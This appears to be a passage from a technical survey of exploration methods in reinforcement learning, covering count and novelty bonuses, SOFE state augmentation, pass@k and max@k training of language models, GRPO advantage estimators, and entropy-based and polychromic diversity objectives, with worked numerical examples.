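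The product of the global and episodic bonuses works in both kinds of task. In the corridor example, every full walk earns the whole episodic bonus, so only the global part distinguishes the corridors. In MultiRoom, the agent starts in different places on different maps, so the global counts rise fairly evenly and the product behaves like the episodic bonus.

For larger tasks, Henaff and colleagues replaced the episodic count with the elliptical bonus from an earlier method called E3B. A network encodes each state as a vector φ. The matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over the states visited so far in the episode, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The bonus is φᵀC⁻¹φ, which is large when φ points in a direction that earlier states did not. If every state has its own coordinate, C is a table of visit counts and the bonus is about 1/N, where N is the state's episodic count.

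On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying this bonus by RND's clearly improved typical performance over E3B alone, but adding the two did not. Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because the global bonus shrinks over training while the episodic one returns to full size in every episode, so the episodic bonus gradually dominates the sum. In a product, relative differences in the global bonus still matter however small it becomes. The product nearly matched RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map never changes. In Habitat, a simulator of photographed homes, it beat the global bonuses but did worse than E3B.

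Resetting the count doesn't remove every difficulty either. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that E3B measures novelty from the current observation. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the history of observations matters instead, and the agent's memory has to summarise it. The choice of bonus and the design of the memory therefore affect each other.

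### Letting the return continue after the game ends

RND changes how the learner handles the end of an episode. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and suspects that a tricky jump leads to a secret room. If she fails, the game ends, but she can start again and loses only the time it takes to replay a familiar section. An ordinary learner's return stops when the game ends, so failure would appear to end her chance of discovering anything more.

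For example, suppose the jump succeeds 20% of the time and leads to bonuses worth 10 in total, while a safe route leads to bonuses worth 2.5. If the return stops at the end of the game, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent takes the safe route. If the return continues into the next game, the agent can try again after a failed jump. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 steps to get back to the jump, a second chance is worth 0.99^100 × V, or about 0.37V, where V is the value of the first. The jump fails 80% of the time, so V = 2 + 0.8 × 0.37V. This makes V about 2.8, which is more than 2.5, so the agent jumps.

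The same change would be a mistake for the game's own points, because an agent whose return continued after the game could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and collect it again. Novelty is harder to exploit this way because visiting a place uses up its bonus, and dying doesn't restore it. Under a count bonus, the agent also can't make later rewards easier to earn, as the agent in the 0-or-10 game did, because global counts never go down.

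Burda and colleagues therefore keep two value estimates. One predicts the points the agent will earn in the rest of the current episode, and the other predicts future bonuses, including those from later episodes. Since the total return is the sum of the returns from points and from bonuses, the learner can train each estimate separately and add them when it updates the policy. The two estimates can also have different discount factors.

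The experiments support continuing the return past the end of an episode more clearly than they support separating the estimates. Among agents trained on the bonus alone, those whose return continued found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, as many as 21 of the first level's 24 in one run. With the game's points included, they still found more rooms but scored about the same on average. Burda and colleagues had also expected separate estimates to help because the bonus changes during training while the reward from points doesn't. But when both returns stopped at the end of the episode, two estimates did no better than one. Separate estimates are still useful because they let the two returns have different endings and discount factors. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the one for bonuses as well made it worse.

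Morere and Ramos also learn two values, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choose actions by Q + κU. Because the two are separate, a designer can change κ during training, or set it to zero to stop exploring immediately, without relearning Q. Drift in the exploration bonus no longer distorts Q, but U still has to adjust as the bonus changes.

### Showing the agent its own counts

Creus Castanyer and colleagues address the problem that the bonus for the same state changes during training. The training program already stores the numbers it uses to calculate the bonus, but the agent normally can't see them. Their framework, Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE), adds these numbers to the agent's input, which is a form of state augmentation. If the input shows that a room has had eight visits, the next visit earns 0.33 no matter when in training it happens.

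The numbers needed are what statisticians call sufficient statistics, which here means that they contain everything about the past that affects the bonus. It must also be possible to update them from the latest step alone, as when a program adds one to a count. Creus Castanyer and colleagues identify them for three types of bonus:

| Type of bonus | Statistics added to the input | How the network receives them |
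|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | The number of visits to every location | A grid of counts, processed by an extra image-reading network |
| E3B's elliptical bonus | The matrix C | The full 512 × 512 matrix, processed by a five-layer image-reading network, or only its diagonal |
| Surprise, meaning how improbable a state is under a bell curve fitted to visited states | The mean and variance of the curve | The numbers themselves |

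In a large 3D world with continuous positions, they divided the map into a 24 × 24 grid and counted visits to each square.

Agents that could see the counts generally covered more of three test mazes and of the 3D world than agents that received the same count bonus without seeing the counts. In a maze where reaching the only reward took 75 coordinated actions, three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with SOFE. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to track the counts itself, but it also did better when given them directly.

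In a further test, Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave trained agents a false record in which every location but one had already been visited. The agents headed for the remaining location, even though nothing else marked it as a goal.

The DeepSea results are less consistent. The baseline was DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first one finds. With the learning algorithm DQN, SOFE scored 0.70 to DeRL's 0.40 on the 20-row grid and 0.42 to DeRL's 0.10 on the 30-row grid. With A2C, another learning algorithm, DeRL scored higher on the 20-row grid (0.42 to 0.11) and on both smaller grids. With a third, PPO, each method scored higher on some grid sizes. The scores also varied widely. For example, SOFE's score with DQN on the 30-row grid had a standard deviation of 0.33.

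Adding the matrix C helped E3B on image-based tasks. E3B could already solve the MiniHack task without SOFE, but in Procgen-Maze, where the maze and its artwork change every episode, it reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. The matrix doesn't capture all of the drift, however, because the network that produces φ also changes during training.

Adding these records to the input gives the agent many more situations to learn about. With ten rooms, the agent can be in ten places, but there are 1,024 possible records of which rooms it has visited. A 32 × 32 maze adds 1,024 counts to the input, and the full matrix C adds 262,144 numbers. With global counts, the agent never meets the same augmented state twice, since every step raises a count, so it can learn only by generalising from similar records. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected neural networks to be better at this than at following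 a reward that drifts for reasons not shown in the input. Their maze results support this expectation, but it would be harder to justify for RND, whose bonus depends on every weight in the predictor network.

SOFE lets the agent observe how its past behavior has changed the current bonus, while RND's continuing return credits its actions with bonuses from later episodes. A designer could use both, since they address different parts of the problem.

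### Counting in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have applied count bonuses to language models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and models often settle early on a few familiar approaches. Counting is difficult here because the state is all the text so far, and two long solutions are almost never identical.

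Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting similar solutions by converting each solution into a vector and sorting the vectors into cells. Most solutions fell into the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them. The researchers instead used two signals from the models themselves: how improbable a solution was under the model that generated it, and how much several value estimates differed. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the difference between value estimates approximates a count bonus. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also rejects plain counts as unsuitable for such large spaces, and RND as too complicated because of its extra networks. It applies an elliptical bonus to the language model's internal representations.

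Another approach estimates counts by flipping coins. Each time a state occurs, the program draws a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the state. The lists are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction is the average of those it has seen for that state. The average of n coin flips has an expected square of 1/n. After four visits that is 0.25, and its square root, 0.5, equals the count bonus. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses this method when training models on human preferences.

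*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty bonus when training language models on mathematics and database queries. A second copy of the language model estimates the novelty of each word or word fragment, and the method keeps only sustained stretches of high novelty. It then compares each solution's bonus with those of other solutions to the same problem, so a general decline in bonuses over training largely cancels out. A cap stops the bonus from outweighing correctness. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 42.2% with one training method and from 42.2% to 44.9% with another. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also rose by about two percentage points on average, though it fell slightly on some benchmarks.

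Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count only final answers, which avoids the problem of comparing solutions. Even after many attempts, their models produced fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus for an answer is 1/√N, where N is how many times the model has given that answer to the same question during training.

This bonus helped models solve more of the training questions, but it didn't reliably improve results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages too many repeats of wrong answers. One check is enough to show an answer is wrong, whereas a slot machine needs many plays because its payouts vary. So they subtracted 0.5 from the bonus, which makes it positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero at the fourth and negative after that. Test results then improved across models and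 datasets.

The improvement is puzzling because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient. It may come from the effects of finite batches, or from an exception they introduced at the same time, which removes the bonus when every answer in a batch is correct.

If the bonus depends on counts over the whole of training, a model can still earn the largest bonus by giving the same rarely seen answer in every attempt of a batch. The batch then contains only one distinct answer, so it is no more likely to include a correct one than a single attempt.

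## Rewarding the best of several attempts: pass@k and max@k

Language-model training usually scores each attempt separately, even when the user needs only one of them to succeed. For example, someone with an automatic proof checker can generate eight candidate proofs and keep one that passes. The natural measure for this use is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct. Max@k is the version for graded scores, the expected highest score among k answers.

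The attempts run in parallel without access to one another's results, so the designer can't add those results to the state, as they could for the improving agent. Researchers instead calculate how much each attempt contributes to the group's score and use that as its reward.

### How pass@k moves effort to hard questions

Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1, pass@8 is 0.57. The gradient follows from the chain rule:

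∇pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Here ∇p is the gradient that ordinary training follows. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where a correct answer changes the outcome. The factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that changes it.

The multiplier is never negative, so for a single question, pass@k pushes the policy in the same direction as ordinary training. The best policy is also unchanged, since a model that can always answer correctly should do so in every attempt and gains nothing from variety.

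The two objectives differ when a model trains on many questions. With k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 for a question the model solves 1% of the time, 3.8 at 10%, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%. Ordinary training gives every question a multiplier of 1, so pass@8 puts more weight on questions with a success rate below about 26% and less on the rest.

This shift can make single answers worse. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. An update lowers the success rate on the easy question to 85% and raises it on the hard one to 7%. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 46%, but average pass@8 rises from 67% to 72%. Eight attempts at the easy question still almost always include a correct answer, so pass@8 barely registers the decline there.

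Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that reweighting questions can make the pass@k gradient oppose the pass@1 gradient only if there are side effects of this kind, where improving on some questions lowers average accuracy. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 86 hard and 464 easy mathematics problems. With equal weights, the problems' gradients on average favoured higher pass@1, but with pass@k weights they opposed it. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty probably increased the contrast.

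They also trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for 500 steps on pass@8. Over five runs, pass@8 on new problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The training therefore makes the model less useful when there is time for only one answer or no reliable way to pick out the correct one.

### When max@k changes the best policy

For max@k with fixed scores, the best policy for one question is still to give the highest-scoring answer every time, but noisy scores can change that. In the example from the discussion of Ranked Reward, strategy A always scores 0.7, while strategy B scores 0.9 in 40% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest. A has the higher mean, and with two attempts it also has the higher expected best score, 0.7 compared with 0.684 for B. With three attempts, B's expected best score rises to 0.77, which is higher than A's.

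Mixing A and B does better still. For k = 2, the best policy uses B in about 45% of attempts and has an expected best score of 0.736. Mixing helps because when one attempt uses A and the other uses B, A guarantees a score of 0.7 and B offers a chance of scoring 0.9.

Uncertainty that all the attempts share has a similar effect. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines, A and B. One always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and there is a 75% chance that B is the one that pays 1. A player with one attempt should always choose B, for an expected payout of 0.75. A player who makes two independent draws and keeps the better payout should choose B with probability 0.75 on each draw, which raises the expected best payout to 0.8125. Choosing the same machine twice can't help,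 because each machine always pays the same amount.

Once the player knows which machine pays, the best policy is again to choose it every time. Nishimori and colleagues therefore use max@k to encourage exploration without a novelty bonus, and the effect fades as uncertainty falls. In ordinary games, an agent can't easily return to the same state and try again, so their algorithm compares learned estimates of each action's value. It uses the changes in these estimates during training as its measure of uncertainty, and k doesn't have to be a whole number. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the algorithm beat a standard method with a bonus for random behaviour, and k between 1.2 and 1.4 worked best.

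Noise in the grader can make max@k training favour answers that are hard to grade. If two answers are equally good but the grader's errors are larger for one of them, that answer has the higher expected best score.

### Estimating the best of k from a batch

Training on max@k requires estimating it from a batch of n answers. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average over every possible group of k answers in the batch. Dividing the batch into separate groups of k would also give an estimate, but it would depend on which answers happened to be grouped together.

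For answers that are either right or wrong, this gives a standard estimator of pass@k, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of correct answers among the n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain only wrong answers. With one correct answer out of four and k = 2, three of the six pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 0.5.

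For graded scores, sort the answers from lowest to highest and call the scores g₁ to gₙ. The answer in position i is the best in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups, since its companions must all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The estimate of max@k is therefore

(1/C(n, k)) · Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) · gᵢ, with i running from k to n.

Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and k = 2. Among the six possible pairs, the best score is 0.2 in one, 0.6 in two and 0.9 in three. The estimate of max@2 is therefore (0.2 + 1.2 + 2.7)/6, or about 0.68, while the mean of the four scores is 0.45. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many batches. It needs at least k answers, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer.

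The program must then divide the credit. It could give both answers in a pair the pair's best score, but that would reward a bad answer for having a good companion. The companion's score doesn't depend on what this answer says, so the program can subtract it as a baseline. What remains is the amount by which an answer beats its companion, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over the three possible companions gives each answer's expected improvement:

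| Score | Improvement over each of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6 |

Walder and Karkhanis multiply these credits by k/n, which is one half here, so that their sum over the batch gives a gradient of the right size. For larger k, they compare each attempt with the best of k − 1 companions.

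An answer's reward now depends on the other answers' scores. If the best answer had scored 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same answer that scored 0.6 would have received a reward of 0.47 instead of 0.3. If all four answers scored 0.9, none would get any reward, since each would be redundant.

For right-or-wrong answers, a correct answer's credit is the share of possible companion groups that contain no other correct answer. When k = n, each answer has only one possible companion group, so a second correct answer removes all the credit. With eight answers and k = 8, two correct answers both earn zero, because either one alone would have been enough. With 16 answers and k = 8, two correct answers each earn 8/15, because slightly more than half of the possible companion groups leave out the other one. Averaging over groups reduces the noise, so Walder and Karkhanis train with k smaller than n.

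### What GRPO does with a group

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also compares answers to the same question, but for a different purpose. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, describe its basic form. For each question, the program samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, the number that multiplies its update:

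advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean works almost exactly like a baseline, as with the batch averages discussed earlier.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If one of eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. In large groups, the expected update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2 when p is 0.5, by 3.3 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and by 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO thus gives extra weight to questions the model almost always solves as well as to those it almost never solves, whereas pass@k favours only the hard ones.

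When all answers in a group have the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. According to *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), this happens in about 85% of groups when a model solves a question 2% of the time and each group has eight answers. Training on pass@k gives rare successes more weight, but the model must still produce one.

### Results with language models

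Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using 16 answers per question. They compared ordinary training with training on larger values of k. The tests covered competition mathematics, programming and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. The table shows the percentage of new questions solved, averaged over three runs.

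| Model and test | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
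| Llama, puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 improved pass@16 but lowered pass@1. On the puzzles, it improved both. Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles during ordinary training, compared with 84% during training with k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis think the larger k improved exploration. That would explain why pass@1 also improved on the puzzles, because a model can't learn to repeat a solution it has never found.

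Changing k during training prevented the drop in pass@1. A run that started with k = 8 and switched to k = 1 after 1,500 steps had higher pass@k than ordinary training for every k above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower.

Researchers agree less about what ordinary training does to pass@k. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), continuing from the 5th pass through the training data to the 20th raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If a question yields even one correct answer in eight attempts, its pass@256 is probably close to 100% already, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256 but can still harm performance on other questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the harm in questions at the edge of the model's ability, where training may settle on a wrong approach before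 the model has sampled the rare correct one.

But pass@k doesn't always fall. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO. Its pass@1 rose from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. This was a single run that stopped at 32 attempts, and the reported losses tend to appear at larger k. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), whose subtitle claims that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. That paper trained no models. Its argument is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how training specialises the model, and the published figures it uses as an illustration still need checking against their source.

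### The dispute over estimators

By 2025, researchers had two ways to train for pass@k. Some, including Walder and Karkhanis, derived the gradient directly. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues kept GRPO and adjusted its advantages, which is called advantage shaping. Thrampoulidis and colleagues argue that the two approaches are closely related. With enough answers per question, a shaping rule that multiplies ∇p by some function of p is equivalent to ordinary training on a different reward, F(p), whose derivative is that function. They call F a surrogate reward.

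GRPO's surrogate is 2·arcsin(√p), because its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). For Chen's method, the surrogate is (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k). Both rise whenever p rises, so both have the same best policy for a single question as the plain score. They differ in how they divide effort during training. The table compares the weights for k = 8, setting the weight of a question with p = 0.5 to 1 in each column:

| Success rate p | Plain score | GRPO | pass@8 | Chen's shaped pass@8 |
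|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.0 | 119 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 | 61 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

Pure pass@k training can therefore neglect questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Chen's group tried blending the shaped advantages with the ordinary ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that for most values of k, this blend comes close to multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − p, which still favours hard questions but much less steeply. The surrogate for this weighting is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it reduces the incentive to perfect questions the model already solves.

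The surrogate describes what a method maximises when it has many answers per question, but not how noisy the method is with the usual 8 or 16. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) address this noise in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They agree that Walder and Karkhanis's gradient is unbiased, but object that its advantages are biased, meaning that they don't average to zero. In the four-score example, the credits were 0, 0.03, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.23. No answer gets a negative credit, so training makes even weak answers more probable when it samples them. This effect cancels out over many batches but adds noise to each one.

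Subtracting the other answers' average credit as a baseline would bias the gradient, because those credits depend partly on how the other answers compared with this one. Takashiro and colleagues therefore remove the answer from the batch and recalculate the others' credits before averaging them. For the answer that scored 0.9, the remaining scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with credits of 0, 0.05 and 0.45. Their average is 0.17, so the corrected advantage is the answer's own credit minus that average, 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43.

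A simpler calculation gives the same number. Pairs that include the 0.9 answer have an average best score of 0.9, and pairs that exclude it average 0.47, a difference of 0.43. The corrected advantages for 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 are −0.23, −0.23, 0.03 and 0.43, which add up to zero. The two weakest answers get the same advantage because neither raises the best score of a pair that includes 0.6 or 0.9.

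Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Average pass@256 was higher than with Walder and Karkhanis's method, by 2.4% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen. GRPO remained competitive when the number of attempts was very small. For Llama, the correction also reduced gradient noise by 77.4%, as measured by a proxy calculated from the optimiser's running averages.

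They also found that Chen's advantages, before division by the standard deviation, are proportional to their own corrected ones, so the shaped version of GRPO was already centred, unlike the directly derived method. However, the correction removes an answer from the batch, which leaves fewer to compare. This means k must be less than the number of answers, and the benefit shrinks as k approaches that limit.

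## Rewarding diversity across a set of episodes

Training on pass@k can make a model's attempts more varied, but only as a means to a correct answer. In other tasks variety is itself the goal, such as when a designer wants a robot to visit every room of a building or a language model to find several different proofs of a theorem.

### Why coverage is not a sum of rewards

Let d(s) be the share of its time that an agent spends in state s, and r(s) the reward for each visit to s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward per step is the sum of r(s) · d(s) over all states. This sum is linear in d, so an extra visit to a state adds the same amount whatever the agent does the rest of the time. The designer can therefore fix the reward for each visit in advance.

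Coverage doesn't split up this way. A common measure of it is the entropy of the visits,

H(d) = −Σ d(s) · log₂ d(s)

which is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state and highest when it spreads its time evenly. With two rooms the maximum is 1 bit. If an agent has visited the right-hand room three times, a visit to the left-hand room raises the entropy of its record from 0 to 0.81 bits. If all three earlier visits were to the left-hand room, the same visit adds nothing.

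The Bellman equation, which defines the value function recursively, needs a fixed reward for each step and a single value for each state, and entropy provides neither. Including a record of the current episode's visits in the state solves only part of the problem. If d describes all of the policy's episodes together, the value of going left in one episode also depends on how often the policy goes left in the others.

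Convex reinforcement learning is the study of objectives that are curved functions of d. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) lists several besides entropy, including avoiding risk and imitating an expert by matching the expert's visit frequencies. An objective to maximise, such as entropy, is technically concave, but researchers use the name "convex" for both kinds.

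### Turning the slope into a reward

The usual method replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it at the current visit frequencies. For entropy, the slope at state s is log₂(1/d(s)) minus a constant. The constant is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate d.
2. Give each state a temporary reward of log₂(1/d(s)).
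3. Find a policy that earns a high return from this reward, using any ordinary algorithm.
4. Mix the new policy with the old ones and start again.

Suppose the agent goes left in 90% of episodes and right in 10%. The temporary rewards are 0.15 for left and 3.32 for right, so the best new policy always goes right. The agent uses this policy in only a quarter of its episodes, because using it in all of them would just reverse the imbalance. This brings the split to 67.5% left and 32.5% right, and the rewards to 0.57 and 1.62. Repeating the step brings the split to about 51% and 49%, where the rewards are almost equal and no policy can gain much.

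Unlike a count bonus, the temporary reward stays fixed within each round, so the Bellman equation holds during that round. Mutti and colleagues credit the first efficient algorithm of this kind to a 2019 paper by Hazan and colleagues. Entropy is concave in the visit frequencies, so gradient ascent on those frequencies can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, although it can if the learner applies it directly to the policy's parameters.

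### An average over infinitely many episodes

The final mixture in this example covers both sides evenly, but each episode goes only one way. Mutti and colleagues object that d is an average over infinitely many episodes, while a real agent runs a limited number. With an ordinary reward this makes no difference, because the expected score of a few episodes equals the score of the average episode. With entropy, the expected score of a few episodes can be lower than the score of the average, but never higher.

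In a simple example, an agent goes left or right in each of two one-step episodes. If its policy is to flip a coin, it spends half its time on each side on average, and the entropy of that average distribution is 1 bit. But in an actual pair of episodes, the agent is equally likely to go the same way twice, for an entropy of 0, or once each way, for an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 0.5 bits. No policy without a memory does better, because one that goes left with probability p gets an expected 2p(1 − p) bits, which is highest at p = 0.5.

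A policy that remembers the first episode and goes the other way in the second gets 1 bit every time. Its average visits are also split evenly, so the infinite-episode objective gives it the same score as the coin flipper. With a finite number of episodes, the gap narrows as the number grows: the coin flipper's expected score is 0.92 bits over ten episodes and 0.99 over a hundred.

Mutti and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong version. The loss is at most

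4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of episodes, T their length, S the number of states and L the steepest slope the objective can have. The limit halves when the number of episodes quadruples. It doesn't strictly cover plain entropy, whose slope is infinite at a state that the agent has never visited.

An upper limit also can't show that large losses occur. For that, Mutti and colleagues computed the best policies for both versions on three small problems and compared them over single episodes:

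- In the exploration problem, the agent had six steps to spread over three states. The policy that was best for one episode visited the states evenly every time. The policy that was best on average chose its actions at random, and some of its episodes came out uneven.
- In the imitation problem, an expert spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the first policy matched these shares exactly, while the second sometimes missed them.
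- In the risk problem, the agent chose between safe and risky investments over five steps, and its score was the average of its worst 40% of outcomes. The first policy could respond to how its investments had turned out so far, and did significantly better.

In each case the better policy used the history of the episode. This is state augmentation again, and Mutti and colleagues show that it works in general. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the state contains the whole history and the agent receives F(d) at the end of the episode, where F(d) is the objective's score for that episode's visits. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For entropy, the current state and the visit counts are enough, because the order of the visits doesn't affect the score. With three states and six steps, there are 729 possible sequences but only 28 possible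 sets of final counts. With many states, there are too many sets of counts to list.

The problems are deliberately tiny, so they show that the loss occurs but not how large it is in realistic tasks. The right objective depends on the use. A researcher who collects a data set from thousands of episodes can safely optimise the average, but someone who deploys a trading strategy once cannot.

### Scoring a set of attempts

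Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, also score a limited number of episodes, but their policy has no memory of its other attempts. In what they call set reinforcement learning, the policy makes n independent attempts from the same starting point, and a function f scores them together. They use the term only for scores that no fixed reward for single attempts could reproduce. The number of different rooms that n attempts reach qualifies, but their average return doesn't, because maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the left-or-right game with sets of two, the best policy that makes independent attempts is the coin flipper, with 0.5 bits.

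Because the attempts are independent, the probability of a set is the product of its members' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The policy gradient therefore multiplies the gradient of every member's log-probability by the same number, the set's score f minus the average score of sets from that starting point. A failed attempt that reaches a new room gets the same credit as the successful attempts in its set. A useless attempt in that set also gets the same credit, but over many sets, useless attempts appear more often in low-scoring sets.

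GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, show that each member of a set can have its own baseline, computed from the other members, without changing the expected gradient. This holds for any set score, not only max@k. Hamid and colleagues, however, rule out separate baselines and treat the shared signal as the defining feature of their framework. The incentive to explore comes from the score itself, and sharing the signal is a choice about how to estimate the gradient.

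That score is the polychromic objective, the average reward of the set multiplied by its diversity. Both factors run from 0 to 1. In the experiments, diversity is the fraction of attempts that are distinct, or 0 if all are alike. For sets of four this gives:

| Attempts in the set | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes by one route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three successes by one route and a failure by another | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
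| Four successes by two routes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four successes by four routes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four failures by four routes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ideally the agent would sample a set of actions at every state it reaches, but with four actions per state there would be over a million branches after ten steps. Hamid and colleagues instead pick some of the states the agent has visited, run eight further attempts from each, and form sets of four from the eight. At all other states they use PPO, a standard policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The method requires an environment that the designer can reset to a chosen state, although a task with a fixed starting state allows a simpler version that compares attempts from the start.

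They tested it in BabyAI and MiniGrid, two families of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball" through rooms with locked doors. Two attempts counted as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms. The agents first learned from expert demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning on 50 layouts. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on those layouts, averaged over three training runs. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method.

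| Task | Demonstrations only | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with count bonus | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Polychromic PPO was clearly best on three tasks and almost level with the best alternative on the other two. Its advantage grew when the agent started in an unfamiliar room, where it succeeded in 60.6% of attempts on Goto, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO. The share of layouts it solved kept rising up to about 80 attempts, while the alternatives levelled off after around 20 attempts. But the method adds both a new objective and extra attempts from the middle of the task, and the comparison with plain PPO doesn't separate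 their effects.

In a second test, a model had to name triangles in graphs it had learned about during training. Training with PPO made more of its answers valid but reduced their variety. Polychromic PPO gave slightly fewer valid answers than PPO, but it named more distinct triangles than any other method, including some triangles that were not in the training data.

### Diversity among language-model answers

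Language models make sampling easier because every answer to a question starts from the same prompt. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) draws a group of answers and forms sets from within it. Eight answers, for example, give 70 different sets of four. Each answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. This advantage can replace the usual one in GRPO or a similar algorithm. A second language model sorts the answers by reasoning strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of strategies in it divided by its size, so four answers with the same strategy have a diversity of 0.25, not 0.

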